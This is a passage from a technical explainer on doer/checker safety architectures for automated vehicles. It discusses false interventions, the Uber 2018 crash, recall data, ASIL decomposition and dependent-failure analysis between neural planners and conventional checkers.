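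These results are compatible with the empty cells in the table. According to Waymo, none of the school-bus or closed-lane events it reported led to a collision, so they add nothing to a count of crashes. Even if such events sometimes hurt people, the effect would be hard to detect. The 11 closed-lane incidents from October 1 to November 9 amount to about 100 a year, so if one in 100 injured somebody, the fleet would have one extra injury a year. The overall record is good evidence that Waymo's cars prevent many ordinary crashes, but we can learn little from it about whether they recognise a closure.

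### Adding rules to the checker

One response is to extend the checker until the table has no empty cells. Waymo's validation layer does some of this by also testing trajectories against traffic laws, but the company's cars still entered closed lanes. Waymo has not disclosed whether the layer had no rule for these closures, its inputs did not show them, or another rule took precedence.

A rule such as "do not enter a closed lane" takes very little code, but to apply it the checker also needs data on which lane a line of cones closes. That data usually comes from a neural network, which would then need the same integrity rating as the checker.

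Rules can also conflict. Waymo's accounts of the school-bus and construction recalls both include a wrong priority between two aims that were each reasonable. A checker with 10 rules has 45 pairs that could conflict, and one with 20 has 190. Engineers would have to decide which rule prevails in each pair that can actually conflict and support those decisions at ASIL D, so the checker would gradually lose the simplicity that was the reason for relying on it.

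Waymo's fix in June improved recognition and changed the order of priority. It also made the cars slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone. Slowing down is the easiest measure to justify, because a false alarm only delays the trip. But the later incidents suggest that the fix as a whole was not enough.

Törngren and colleagues suggest filling gaps in the rules with a general risk estimate that the car calculates as it drives. This could help with unusual traffic, but it would help with a flooded road only if the estimate accounted for deep water, which again requires the missing information.

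The car can also ask a person for the information, but the January school-bus event shows the risk. If the answer "No" can release a waiting car, then the assistant, the video link and the wording of the question are all part of the checker. A safer design would let the assistant keep the car stopped but not overrule an extended stop arm. That design needs a reliable way to detect the arm.

### Restricting where the car drives

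A restriction can cover a hazard that nobody knows how to detect. After the flood in San Antonio, Waymo changed its maps and weather controls on the same day to keep cars away from higher-speed roads with a raised risk of flooding. In November it stopped driverless freeway rides. A conventional checker can enforce a rule such as "stay off these roads" because it needs only a map and the car's position. Törngren and colleagues expect safety constraints to be easier to define under well-controlled driving conditions, because many traffic hazards become unlikely or disappear.

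Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that the pause left passengers without freeway rides in every market where Waymo had offered them, although California's order covered only one state. Waymo had begun offering these rides to passengers in California in November 2025. According to Sataua, it had already paused them once, after the incidents in May, and started to bring them back in late July. Rides on city streets continued, and Waymo says it provides more than half a million of them a week.

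Some restrictions would leave the car very few roads to drive on. School buses stop on ordinary residential streets, so a car that had to avoid the buses would have to stay off many of these streets before and after school. Police may direct traffic on any road after a crash. Törngren and colleagues acknowledge that designers can narrow the operating conditions only so far before the vehicle stops being useful. Restrictions that depend on the weather also need reliable forecasts or measurements, because the car has to leave a flooding road before the water gets deep.

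### Rating part of the network

The remaining option is to develop a small network to a high integrity level for a narrow recognition task, such as detecting an extended stop arm. The planner could then stay at QM for that hazard. The evidence needed depends on how often a mistake injures someone. Suppose a car meets a stopped school bus once in 100 hours, and one wrongful pass in 1,000 injures a child. To limit such injuries to one in 100 million hours, the car may wrongly pass at most one bus in 1,000. About 3,000 representative encounters without a mistake would support this with 95% confidence. If one wrongful pass in 10 injures a child, about 300,000 such encounters would be needed.

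As with any network, tests alone would not earn the rating, but a small detector with one task is a more realistic candidate than a whole planner. It would have to feed a fixed rule that keeps the car stationary while the bus's arm is out. In many of the events in autumn 2025, the car had already stopped or slowed for the bus before other software moved it on, so a highly rated detector would not have prevented them if the planner could overrule it.

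The detector would also have to stay separate when developers retrain the rest of the system. The feature behind the school-bus violations had existed for some time but caused them only after Waymo changed the prediction method. Keeping a separate, slowly changing detector for each hazard conflicts with how Waymo is developing its system. The company argues that specialized modules become impossible to maintain at scale and has been merging them into fewer, larger models.

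Police gestures are a poor candidate for this approach. They vary too much for a small detector. Vision-language models can interpret them, but Waymo considers these models too slow for real-time control and too weak at spatial reasoning. Such a model could keep a waiting car stopped, but an unrated network or a person would still make the decision to drive on.

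## What do false interventions cost?

A checker makes a false intervention when it overrides a safe action. For example, a rule that slows a car near every parked van will usually do so unnecessarily, because there is rarely a child behind the van. A missed intervention occurs when the checker lets an unsafe action through. False interventions annoy passengers and can hurt people, but a designer who tries too hard to prevent them may disable the protection itself.

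### Why a simple checker rejects safe actions

A checker is easier to verify if it describes the surroundings crudely, but a crude description is safe only if it exaggerates the danger. For example, a checker could represent every other car as a circle, so that it only has to compare a distance with a radius. A circle around a car 4.8 metres long and 1.8 metres wide needs a radius of 2.56 metres. The car extends only 0.9 metres to each side of its centre, so the circle blocks 1.66 metres of free road on either side. When two such cars pass each other in the middle of lanes 3.5 metres wide, they are 1.7 metres apart, but the checker calculates a gap of 4 centimetres. If the other car is 5 centimetres closer, the checker rejects an ordinary pass.

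A rectangle would solve this problem, but the checker would then need each car's heading. That means more code to verify and another measurement that can be wrong.

False interventions also happen when the doer and checker each calculate where the car can drive. *Formal Verification of an Approach for Systematic False Positive Mitigation* (Mehmed, Steiner and Čaušević) describes a checker that draws a less precise outline around an obstacle than the planner does. The planner's safe trajectory crosses the edge of the outline, so the checker rejects it. Some designs also stop the car whenever the two descriptions of the surroundings differ. *The Safety Shell* (Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues, 2023) criticizes this approach because the outputs of two different perception systems differ in many ways that don't matter.

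### Moving the threshold

A designer can make a checker less cautious, but it will then miss more dangers. Suppose the car that needs 75 metres to stop has a distance sensor whose errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 metres. The checker brakes when the measured distance to an obstacle is below a threshold. It should brake when the true distance is 74 metres and not override the planner when it is 84.

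| Threshold | Missed interventions at 74 m | False interventions at 84 m |
|---|---|---|
| 76 m | 16% | 0.003% |
| 78 m | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| 79 m | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 80 m | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| 82 m | 0.003% | 16% |

The two percentages never add up to less than 1.2%, which is also the minimum that the inequality by Wan and colleagues gives for a single reading from this sensor. Reducing the total further would therefore take better data rather than a cleverer rule. If the standard deviation were 1 metre, a threshold of 79 metres would bring both error rates down to about 3 in 10 million.

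### Ten decisions a second

Even a tiny error rate produces many false interventions, because the checker decides so often. At ten decisions a second, it makes 36,000 an hour. If it wrongly rejects one safe action in 100,000 and the errors are independent, it intervenes falsely about once every 2.8 hours. If the planner fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours, there would be about 360 false interventions for every dangerous failure.

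Errors are rarely independent, because a reflection that misleads the checker is usually still there a tenth of a second later. If a false alarm lasts 2 seconds on average, the same 0.36 wrong decisions an hour come in groups of 20, and the car brakes falsely only once every 56 hours. But braking at 6 m/s² for 2 seconds takes 12 m/s off the car's speed, compared with 0.6 m/s for a single wrong decision.

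Correlation between errors also determines whether the checker can avoid false interventions by waiting for a second rejection before it brakes. If errors were independent, this would reduce false interventions to about one in 280,000 hours and add 3 metres to the stopping distance. If each wrong rejection has a 95% chance of being followed by another, which gives the average of 20 per episode, waiting for a second rejection prevents only 5% of false interventions. Preventing 95% of them would require waiting almost 6 seconds, which is longer than the car takes to stop.

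Errors can also be correlated across a fleet. If a steel bridge sets off the checker, every car brakes there on every trip. An average rate per hour then greatly understates the risk on that road. However, engineers can find the cause and correct it.

### Needless braking on the road

The danger of a false intervention depends largely on how long it lasts. For example, the car might brake at 6 m/s² for no reason while another car follows 30 metres behind, both travelling at 30 m/s. If the driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes equally hard, they still hit the car with a speed difference of 9 m/s. If the false braking lasts only half a second, the gap is still 26 metres when the driver reacts, and the cars don't collide.

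Automatic emergency braking in ordinary vehicles provides real cases of false interventions. Claims Journal (2019) reports on an investigation of Nissan Rogue cars that braked with nothing ahead. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) covers Daimler trucks, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* (2026) covers several Hyundai models. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) covers a fleet of automated vehicles.

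| Vehicles | Complaints or reports | Crashes | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nissan Rogue | More than 840 | 14 | 5 |
| Daimler trucks, about 250,000 | 347 | 24 | 13 reports of injury, 1 report with a fatality |
| Hyundai, 421,078 | 376 | 4 | 4 |
| Zoox, 258 | Not stated | 4 | 3 crashes with injury |

Many of these figures come from complaints and allegations, and drivers are more likely to report a crash than a brief jolt. Those figures can't show how often needless braking occurs or what share of it ends in a crash. Daimler told the regulator that the vast majority of its false activations were very short and slowed the truck by 5 mph.

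Hyundai's recall is a clear case of the threshold trade-off. According to the report, the cars braked early because their camera software was "conservatively tuned", and the remedy changes when the system activates and at what distance. The report doesn't cover how this affects missed interventions. The Daimler data also lacks this information, which makes it hard to interpret. One of the four braking systems in the trucks, Wabco OnGuard, had a much lower rate of complaints than the others. It may be the better system, or it may brake less often, even when braking is needed.

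All four Zoox collisions involved a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. According to the recall notice (NHTSA, 2025), the vehicles could brake hard when, for example, a cyclist entered a nearby crosswalk or a motorcyclist approached rapidly from behind. Braking in response to the motorcyclist makes a collision more likely.

A hazard analysis must therefore treat needless braking as a separate hazard. If one false emergency stop in 1,000 caused a fatal crash, and the limit were one such crash in 100 million hours, the checker could make at most one false stop in 100,000 hours. If errors are independent, that limit is about 3 wrong rejections in 10 billion decisions. The checker needs a high integrity level for avoiding needless braking as well as for braking when necessary.

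### One second of suppressed braking

Uber's engineers delayed the brakes to prevent false alarms. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes how this delay operated in the fatal crash in Arizona in March 2018. The car was travelling at about 44 mph when it detected the pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
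|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detects the pedestrian, and the software labels her a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 2.6 | The software labels her a bicycle, still outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | The software labels her an unknown object partly in the lane and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | The software predicts a bicycle fully in the car's path, and steering around it is no longer possible. Suppression of braking begins |
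| 0.2 | Suppression ends. The car sounds a warning and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The human operator takes the wheel, at 39 mph |

The software could brake at up to 7 m/s², and the deceleration could grow by at most 5 m/s² each second. If avoiding a collision required more than this, as it could when the software recognised a danger late, the software took no evasive action for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second, but no warning prompted her to. Uber told investigators that it feared false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. After that second, the car would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision, not merely to make the impact less severe.

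The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how the delay affected the impact speed. The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when suppression began. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 18 mph. But deceleration could increase only gradually, so even without suppression the impact speed would have been about 35 mph. The limit on how quickly braking could increase therefore mattered more than the one-second delay. After the crash, Uber raised that limit to 20 m/s² per second, which would have reduced the impact speed without suppression to about 23 mph.

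Volvo had equipped the car with a separate automatic emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians and could have served as a checker, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The companies said this was because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brake controller had no way to resolve conflicting commands.

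Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. These are a manufacturer's results and assume ideal sensors, but in track tests by Thatcham Research in Britain, the same car model also avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She had been streaming a television show on her phone, and an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. But Uber had made her the main safeguard while removing others. The investigators accepted that briefly suppressing a manoeuvre can be reasonable in a system under development. They criticized the combination of this delay, not braking when a crash was unavoidable, and disabling Volvo's system.

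When Uber resumed testing, it kept Volvo's system active and removed the suppression. It reported no increase in false alarms. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the cars drove at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop.

### Braking gently before braking hard

A checker can also respond to an uncertain danger in stages. For the car at 30 m/s, the checker could start braking at 3 m/s² when an obstacle is 150 metres away, and switch to 6 m/s² only if the car reaches the 75-metre limit. If the obstacle is a false reading that disappears after half a second, the car loses 1.5 m/s of speed instead of 3 m/s.

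Hanselaar and colleagues provide a formula for how early the gentler response must start. If v is the speed, a the gentler deceleration and a_L the hardest available, the time before the last safe moment for full braking is

t = (v/2)(1/a − 1/a_L)

In the example, this gives 2.5 seconds. The sensors must therefore detect obstacles at twice the distance, where they are usually less accurate, so there may be more false alarms, even though each is milder. A lidar with a range of 75 metres can't support the early stage. The early stage also doesn't help when a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead.

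The early stage needs few extra rated parts. An unrated network can request gentle braking as long as it can't delay the full braking at 75 metres, and a simple rated limiter keeps its requests below 3 m/s². Synergistic Simplex also varies the strength of its response, but this requires correct lane detection.

### Planning inside the checker's limits

Many false interventions happen because the planner has no information about what the checker will accept. In Mehmed and colleagues' design, the checker sends its map of free space to the planner, which plans a trajectory within the overlap between that map and its own. The checker still tests the trajectory against its own map. As with the similar link in Synergistic Simplex, an error in this link can't weaken the final test. The link therefore doesn't need a high integrity rating to prevent missed interventions, but the checker's map does.

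They then proved that this design has no false interventions under certain assumptions. They modeled both the real driving system and an ideal one that never fails, and compared their outputs using k-induction. This method first shows that a property holds in every state the system can reach in its first few steps, and then that if it holds for k steps in a row, it also holds in the next. Under those assumptions, whenever the planner works correctly, the real system does the same as the ideal one unless the checker's map is faulty. If the map is faulty, the real system may output nothing, so that a backup has to take over, or output a different trajectory that the checker has accepted.

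The proof depends heavily on what counts as a fault:

- Only one of the three parts (the planner, the checker's map and the final test) fails at a time.
- The final test meets ASIL D and outputs nothing if it fails.
- When both maps are correct, the planner can always find a trajectory in the overlap.

The proof covers only disagreements between two working parts. If the checker's map contains an obstacle that doesn't exist, the map is faulty by definition, so the proof does not rule out the car stopping for it. In the model, a planner also counts as correct only if it stays within the overlap. A conventional planner can follow such a constraint exactly, but a neural network may produce a safe trajectory outside the overlap. The checker would reject that trajectory, and under the proof's definitions, the rejection would be the planner's fault.

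The car is also no less cautious when there are fewer interventions. In the paper's example, obstacles in the merged map block three lanes, so the car moves to the fourth, and the passengers get a less direct trip instead of an emergency stop.

### Several complete driving systems

The Safety Shell replaces the single planner with two or more channels. Each channel has its own description of the surroundings and its own planner, and can continue the journey by itself. An arbiter tests every channel's trajectory against every channel's description. If the predicted risk is too high in any of these tests, the arbiter calculates how long the car can follow that trajectory before it must brake fully to stay safe.

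The arbiter waits during this time in case the current channel corrects itself. In one simulated test, the first channel placed a pedestrian too far from the road, while the second predicted a collision. The car had 1.6 seconds left before the last safe moment to brake. The arbiter was set to consider the second channel when 1.5 seconds remained, so it waited one cycle and then switched. The car continued without an emergency stop. Uber's software also waited, but it began only when its permitted braking could no longer prevent the crash.

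Hanselaar and colleagues compared the Safety Shell with other designs in simulation, at speeds from 8 to 25 m/s. In one test, the second channel detected a pedestrian who wasn't there. In others, one or two channels missed a real person or vehicle.

| Design | Trips completed with a ghost in the lane | Average peak braking for the ghost | Trips completed when the first channel misses an object | Crashes when the first two channels miss it |
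|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doer/checker with emergency braking | 0% | 8 m/s² | 0% | 100% |
| Planning in the overlap of two maps | 100% | 0.6 m/s² | 100% | 100% |
| RSS limits with three perception systems | 0% | 8 m/s² | 50% | 0% |
| Safety Shell, two channels | 100% | 0.2 m/s² | 100% | 100% |
| Safety Shell, three channels | 100% | 0.2 m/s² | 100% | 0% |

Planning in the overlap handles the ghost almost as well as the Safety Shell does, and it needs only one full planner. The Safety Shell does better mainly when the first planner proposes something dangerous. In those tests, the Safety Shell's other channel completed every trip, while the overlap design had to stop.

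The simulations favour all the designs somewhat, because every channel predicted other road users' movements perfectly unless the test introduced an error. The third channel also avoided the shared error only because the researchers didn't introduce it there. They acknowledge that nobody has a method for measuring how different two channels are. If a ghost blocked the whole road, no channel would have a way around it.

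The arbiter is far more complex than a distance rule. With three channels, it compares three trajectories with three descriptions of the surroundings and estimates the probability and severity of each possible accident. The researchers set the acceptable risk by their own sense of what felt unreasonable. In a driverless car, the whole arbiter would have to meet ASIL D. So would the emergency manoeuvre and at least one channel's description, because combining QM elements never produces an ASIL rating.

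The remaining channels could stay at QM, because they can add detected dangers but not remove them. Hanselaar and colleagues suggest that future versions could give less weight to objects that are probably not real. That would reduce false interventions, but an unrated channel could then cause the system to discount a real pedestrian.

### A fallback that keeps driving

In doer/checker/fallback designs, the checker will still sometimes be wrong, but the consequences are less severe. The fallback is a second driving system that can steer to the roadside or continue at reduced speed, so a false alarm doesn't leave the car standing in a motorway lane.

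Fraunhofer's *Architectures for Safe Automated Driving* (2024) summarizes a comparison of published designs by a working group of companies and researchers. The group assessed the designs for availability, reliability, scalability, simplicity, cybersecurity and their handling of functional insufficiencies. The designs it judged most suitable combined a doer, a checker and a fallback. The assessment was qualitative, and the summary gives no rates of false interventions.

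The fallback is expensive to develop because it needs its own perception and planning, built to a high integrity level. It can be much simpler than the main planner if it only has to reach the nearest safe place to stop, but it must still find the lane and avoid other traffic on the way. The working group identified sufficient independence between the parts as a key challenge. For instance, if the fallback gets its list of obstacles from the checker, a nonexistent obstacle that triggers the switch will also be in the fallback's path, and the car will still brake for it.

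## How is independence between the network and the checker shown?

A shared list of obstacles is easy to find on a system diagram, but other dependencies are harder to spot. Two computers from different suppliers may run off the same battery, and engineers may have tuned two obstacle detectors on the same recordings. ISO 26262 requires designers to look for such dependencies in a dependent-failure analysis before they lower a rating through decomposition.

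### Common causes and cascades

exida's *ISO 26262 Independence and Related Terms*, a guide from a certification company, explains the vocabulary using the standard's 2011 edition. Two failures are dependent if the probability of both isn't simply the product of their separate probabilities. In a common-cause failure, a single event makes both elements fail, as when a flat battery shuts down the planner and the checker. In a cascading failure, one element fails and makes the other fail, as when a crashed planner floods a data link and the checker's braking command never arrives.

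A checker's benefit can be greatly reduced if its failures are linked to the network's. Suppose the network and the checker each miss one obstacle in 100. If their misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle one time in 10,000. But suppose 2% of obstacles appear in fog, and the network and the checker each independently miss half of those and none of the others. Each still misses one obstacle in 100 overall, but both miss the same obstacle one time in 200, 50 times as often.

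According to exida, two elements are independent if no common-cause or cascading failure between them violates a safety goal. Freedom from interference is weaker because it rules out only cascading failures. Two computers that never affect each other but share a battery can be free from interference without being independent. Independence still allows dependent failures that don't violate a safety goal. For example, if the battery dies but a separately powered brake unit stops the car in time, both computers have failed together without violating the goal of avoiding a collision with traffic ahead.

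*Independence and Non-interference* (2009) identifies independence as particularly necessary between a function and its safety mechanism. The planner and its checker have this relationship. ISO 26262 requires "sufficient" independence but sets no numerical threshold in its definition, so the designer has to argue that independence is sufficient for each possible cause of dependent failure.

If the argument for independence fails, both requirements keep the original integrity level. A single unresolved common cause of failure can therefore return the planner to ASIL D, which manufacturers have no established way to reach with a large network.

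### The analysis in five steps

In the earlier example of the car at 30 m/s, the planner relies on a neural network that reads cameras and a lidar. The checker has its own computer, a second lidar, a conventional obstacle detector and a distance rule. An annex to Part 9 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* offers a framework for identifying dependent failures. *Importance of Dependent Failure Analysis for Safety-Critical IP and SoCs*, from the chip-design software company Synopsys, lists the main things to look for, including coupling factors (features or relationships that link the failures of two elements) and dependent failure initiators (the events that set those failures off).

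Here is the analysis for one coupling factor, the calibration of the sensors:

1. **List what the two elements share.** The lidars are separate, but the factory aligns both of them, and the cameras, against the same target board.
2. **Find an event that could disturb both.** Somebody knocks the board 2° out of line.
3. **Trace the path to each element.** Every direction that the sensors report is now wrong by 2°, which is 2.6 metres at a distance of 75 metres. A person in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane appears to be in the next lane. The planner therefore holds its speed, and the checker approves.
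4. **Choose a countermeasure.** The checker tests its alignment during driving. When the car drives straight ahead, stationary objects should appear to move straight back.
5. **Verify it.** Engineers turn the lidar by 2° on purpose and confirm that the test detects the error.

The table applies the same steps to eight shared items:

| Shared item | Event | Effect on planner and checker | Countermeasure | Verification |
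|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | The main battery's voltage collapses | Both computers stop, and nothing commands the brakes | A second battery for the checker, brakes and steering | Cut the main supply on a moving car |
| Clock | The clock signal drops to half speed | The planner is late, and so is the timer that should notice | A separate clock for the checker | Slow the planner's clock and time the checker's response |
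| Sensors | Mud covers the roof unit that holds both lidars | Both lose their lidar view of the road | Move the checker's lidar to the front bumper | Cover the roof unit and put a dummy in the lane |
| Map | The map lacks a planned lane closure | The planner enters the lane, and the checker approves | A second map source, with a lane off limits if either source closes it | Delete the closure from one source |
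| Calibration | Somebody knocks the target board out of line | Both place a person in the wrong lane | An alignment test during driving | Turn the lidar by 2° |
| Time synchronisation | The central time signal jumps by half a second | Both treat old readings as new and place a lorry 15 metres too far away | A separate timer that measures the age of each reading | Inject the jump and confirm that the car brakes |
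| Software library | A geometry routine is wrong at certain angles | Both misplace the same obstacle | A different library for the checker, or ASIL D development of the shared one | Compare the results with exact values at all angles |
| Specification | It defines an obstacle as anything taller than 30 centimetres | Both ignore a tyre lying flat | A second team derives a definition from crash records | Put excluded objects in the car's path |

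As the library row shows, the designer can either separate the elements or keep the shared part and develop it to the full integrity level. The second option suits small items such as a geometry routine, but not a large perception network.

The specification is the easiest item to overlook because it isn't a component. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions* defines a common cause as "a single specific event or root cause", and a mistaken requirement fits that definition. If the 30-centimetre rule is wrong, separate teams with separate tools can each implement it perfectly, and both products will pass every test against the specification. Only a test of the specification itself can reveal the error.

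A countermeasure can also introduce a new link. If the second battery charges through the same converter as the first, a voltage surge in the converter could destroy both. Engineers therefore have to repeat the analysis after each change. The table is for a network and checker on separate computers. A shared chip would add links through memory, timing and the processor.

Independence still has to be shown when the checker has a formal proof, because proofs for Simplex designs normally assume that certain components are correct. Bansal and colleagues, for example, assume that lane detection is correct. Any component that the proof assumes to be correct should go on the list in step 1 if the planner also uses it.

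### Links that come from training and testing

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) describes the safety method behind BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road. In the paper's simplified example, one channel drives comfortably and three others supervise it, one using radar, one using a camera and one using lidar. If at least two of the three detect that the car is too close to an obstacle, the car brakes hard. The supervising channels use neural networks to track objects, so they can share weaknesses from training.

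BMW's engineers train the three networks on independent datasets to make simultaneous failures less likely. They also analyse the training and evaluation tools for errors, since one bug in a tool could affect all three networks. However, independent datasets can still have the same gaps. For example, if two fleets record only in the same dry city, neither dataset will include snow.

A conventional checker has no training data, but its engineers still choose thresholds and noise filters by testing them on recordings. If they use the same recordings as the network's developers, the network and the checker may both work well in the recorded situations and poorly elsewhere.

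The labels used in testing can create a less obvious link between the network and the checker. Labelling by hand is expensive, so a team may test the checker on recordings labelled by the planner's network. Suppose 10,000 pedestrians appear in the recordings. The network misses 100 of them, and the checker misses 60, including 50 that the network also missed. The labels cover only 9,900 pedestrians, so the test counts 10 misses, or 0.1%, when the true rate is 0.6%. It leaves out all 50 joint misses, which are the ones most likely to end in a collision.

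The checker correctly detects the other 50 pedestrians that the network missed, but the test counts these detections as false alarms because the labels show nobody there. If an engineer then adjusts the checker to remove the "false alarms", the checker will start to miss the same people as the network.

Software updates can invalidate a previously correct independence analysis. For example, developers might retrain the planner's network with the checker's lidar as an extra input to improve detection. The checker is unchanged, but the two parts now share a sensor. Engineers therefore need to review each release against the list of shared items, including the origin of the training data and labels.

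Werling and colleagues record the raw sensor data from their test-track experiments so they can run each new software version on the same data without repeating the experiments. Replaying the data can reveal whether an update has introduced new joint misses. But recordings can't show how a new planner changes what the sensors detect, for instance by following other vehicles more closely.

### Extending the analysis to functional insufficiencies

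ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions, so heavy rain that degrades two healthy sensors is outside its scope, although the result can be the same as that of a shared electrical fault. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Sari and Reuss, SAE, 2019) proposes several ways to extend dependent-failure analysis to shortcomings that are not malfunctions. It considers the whole chain from cameras, radar and lidar through perception to decisions.

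The five steps still work for performance limits, but the event is now a condition such as rain or low sun. According to Werling and colleagues, technical measures can often prevent common hardware and software faults. For performance limits, using different types of sensor can reduce the influence of a common factor but often can't eliminate it. The designer then has to include the remaining dependence in the risk estimate.

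Their example is rain, which shortens the distance at which a car detects obstacles and also makes the road slippery. With invented numbers for the motorway car:

| | Detection distance | Stopping distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 100 m | 75 m (6 m/s²) | Stops in time |
| Rain affects detection only | 80 m | 75 m | Stops in time |
| Rain affects braking only | 100 m | 90 m (5 m/s²) | Stops in time |
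| Rain affects both | 80 m | 90 m | Impact at 10 m/s |

A car could pass separate tests of detection in the rain and braking on a wet track and still crash in the rain.

Sensors that work on different physical principles can still have trouble detecting the same object. Werling and colleagues report that radar and lidar software both sometimes fail to distinguish stationary objects from the background, so both may miss the same one. A stationary lorry on a motorway is one of the main dangers the checker is meant to guard against. In BMW's design, the comfort channel uses all the sensors that the supervising channels use. If only the camera misses an object, radar and lidar can still trigger the brakes, but a condition that defeats two of the sensors can cause errors in both the comfort channel and the supervising channels' vote.

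To find such conditions, BMW's specialists list factors that might affect each detector and test them on a track. Werling and colleagues show with simulated data that the choice of tests affects which factors are found to matter. They consider four factors that could affect how early a sensor detects a car partly blocking the lane: the blocking car's position, its angle, the speed of the approaching car, and rain. In the first 100 runs, they change one factor at a time and find that position and speed matter. In a second set of 96 runs, they test all 16 combinations and find that the angle matters too.

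The first set misses the angle because of how it interacts with speed. In the formula that generated the data, the two terms that contain the angle are

−2x₂ − 2x₂x₃

where x₂ is the angle and x₃ the speed, each coded as −1 for low and +1 for high. At low speed the terms cancel, so the angle has no effect. At high speed they add up to −4x₂. The first set of runs varied the angle only at low speed. In the same way, a test for common causes could show that neither low sun nor a wet road defeats both detectors and still miss that the combination does. The number of combinations doubles with each factor, from 16 for four factors to 1,024 for ten, so engineers need to select combinations carefully when the list is long.

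Engineers usually drop factors with little influence to keep the analysis manageable. Werling and colleagues keep a weak factor if it affects several detectors, because it can raise the risk of a joint failure. When they can identify a common cause, they split the data by that cause and estimate failure rates separately. In the earlier fog example, separate estimates for foggy and clear conditions would give the correct rate of one joint miss in 200.

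A manufacturer can never be certain that the list of conditions is complete. Hanselaar and colleagues conclude from their survey that no current design-stage method is guaranteed to prevent every functional insufficiency, so the manufacturer must continue the analysis after cars go on sale. In one of Werling and colleagues' examples, a team works around the clock to examine every emergency stop in the fleet, and the manufacturer disables the feature on a stretch of road if incidents unexpectedly cluster there.

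Performance limits can also prevent decomposition, and better independence doesn't solve this. BMW's example allows the car to fail to avoid a partly blocking vehicle in at most one of 2 million encounters, and no single detector is that reliable. Decomposition requires each channel to satisfy the requirement by itself. None of the three channels does, so all three keep the original level, ASIL B, even though they are mostly independent. The same condition applies to the checker in a D(D) + QM(D) split. If its lidar can't detect a lorry in fog, the checker doesn't satisfy the requirement in fog, however little it shares with the planner.

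Werling and colleagues suggest checking the conditions for decomposition with a numerical analysis of how software faults and performance limits interact. The industry would first have to agree on the assumptions, perhaps in a revised standard.

Some of that work is under way in The Autonomous, an industry initiative that TTTech Auto started in 2019. Its working group on architecture published the comparison that favoured doer/checker/fallback designs. Fraunhofer says the group then began work on how to argue sufficient independence. According to AEEmobility's *The Autonomous*, the group's second report, from September 2025, includes a method for assessing the independence of subsystems. A common method would make designs easier to compare, but manufacturers would still need test data for their own sensors and software.

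### Evidence for an assessor

Manufacturers often argue for independence by citing diversity, such as different teams, sensors or algorithms. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) explains that the benefit depends on how strongly the failures are correlated. Experiments sponsored by NASA, the nuclear industry and others have repeatedly found that diverse versions do not fail independently. Planning the training carefully can make learned components more diverse, but the same paper found very little practical advice on how to do this efficiently.

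It also matters whether the network and the checker make the same error. If the network misses a person and the checker places the person 10 metres too close, the car still brakes, but it doesn't if both miss the person. An assessor should therefore ask for a description of the joint failures as well as their number.

| Evidence offered | Weakness | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Different teams wrote the two detectors | Both may have followed the same specification | A count of joint misses on the same recordings |
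| The networks have different training data | Both datasets may lack the same situations | The origin of each dataset, and tests in situations that neither covers |
| Cameras and lidar use different physics | Rain and fog can degrade both | Tests of both at the same time in bad weather |
| The checker passed a large test | The planner's network may have produced the labels | Labels from people or from a more accurate reference sensor |
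| The diagram shows two power supplies | They may share a converter | A test that cuts the main supply on a moving car |

Evidence of design diversity is weaker than measurements of joint failures, but it is still worth having because a design without diversity is very likely to have such failures. Werling and colleagues use different sensors and independent training data to support an assumption of independence. This is a reasonable starting point, but in their own example radar and lidar miss the same stationary object, so an assessor should also ask for measurements.

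An assessor should be especially careful with a combined failure rate. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) states that the probability that two neural networks working in parallel are both wrong equals the product of their error rates only if their errors are independent. Two error rates of one in 1,000 therefore don't support a claim of one in a million without separate evidence of independence.

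*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) provides templates for safety arguments, including one for a safety monitor that supervises a system with a learned component. Good structure makes gaps in an argument easier to find, but a manufacturer can complete a template without having tested whether the network and the monitor fail together.

The assessors also need the right expertise. Koopman warns in *Independence and Safety* that technical experts can easily tell a story in which reviewers without enough technical knowledge find no fault. For example, a review board with strong general safety skills but shallow knowledge of machine learning would probably notice a shared battery, yet might not ask which network produced the labels. Koopman adds that fear of being fired or a close friendship with the developers can compromise a reviewer's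 judgement, so the assessors must be independent themselves.

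## How safe may the pair be claimed to be?

The network causes an accident only if it proposes something unsafe and the checker lets the proposal through. If the network makes r unsafe proposals an hour, the rate of unsafe outcomes is

r × P(the checker misses | the proposal is unsafe)

where the bar means "given that". The second factor counts the checker's misses only in situations where the network has already failed. It can be far higher than the checker's average miss rate.

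Suppose the car meets an obstacle that it must brake for once an hour. In a million such encounters, the network proposes to drive on in 1,000, and the checker misses the obstacle in 100. The network therefore makes 10⁻³ unsafe proposals an hour, and the checker misses 10⁻⁴ of the obstacles on average. The safety of the pair depends on how many of these encounters are the same ones:

| How the failures fall | Encounters per million in which both fail | Unsafe outcomes per hour |
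|---|---|---|
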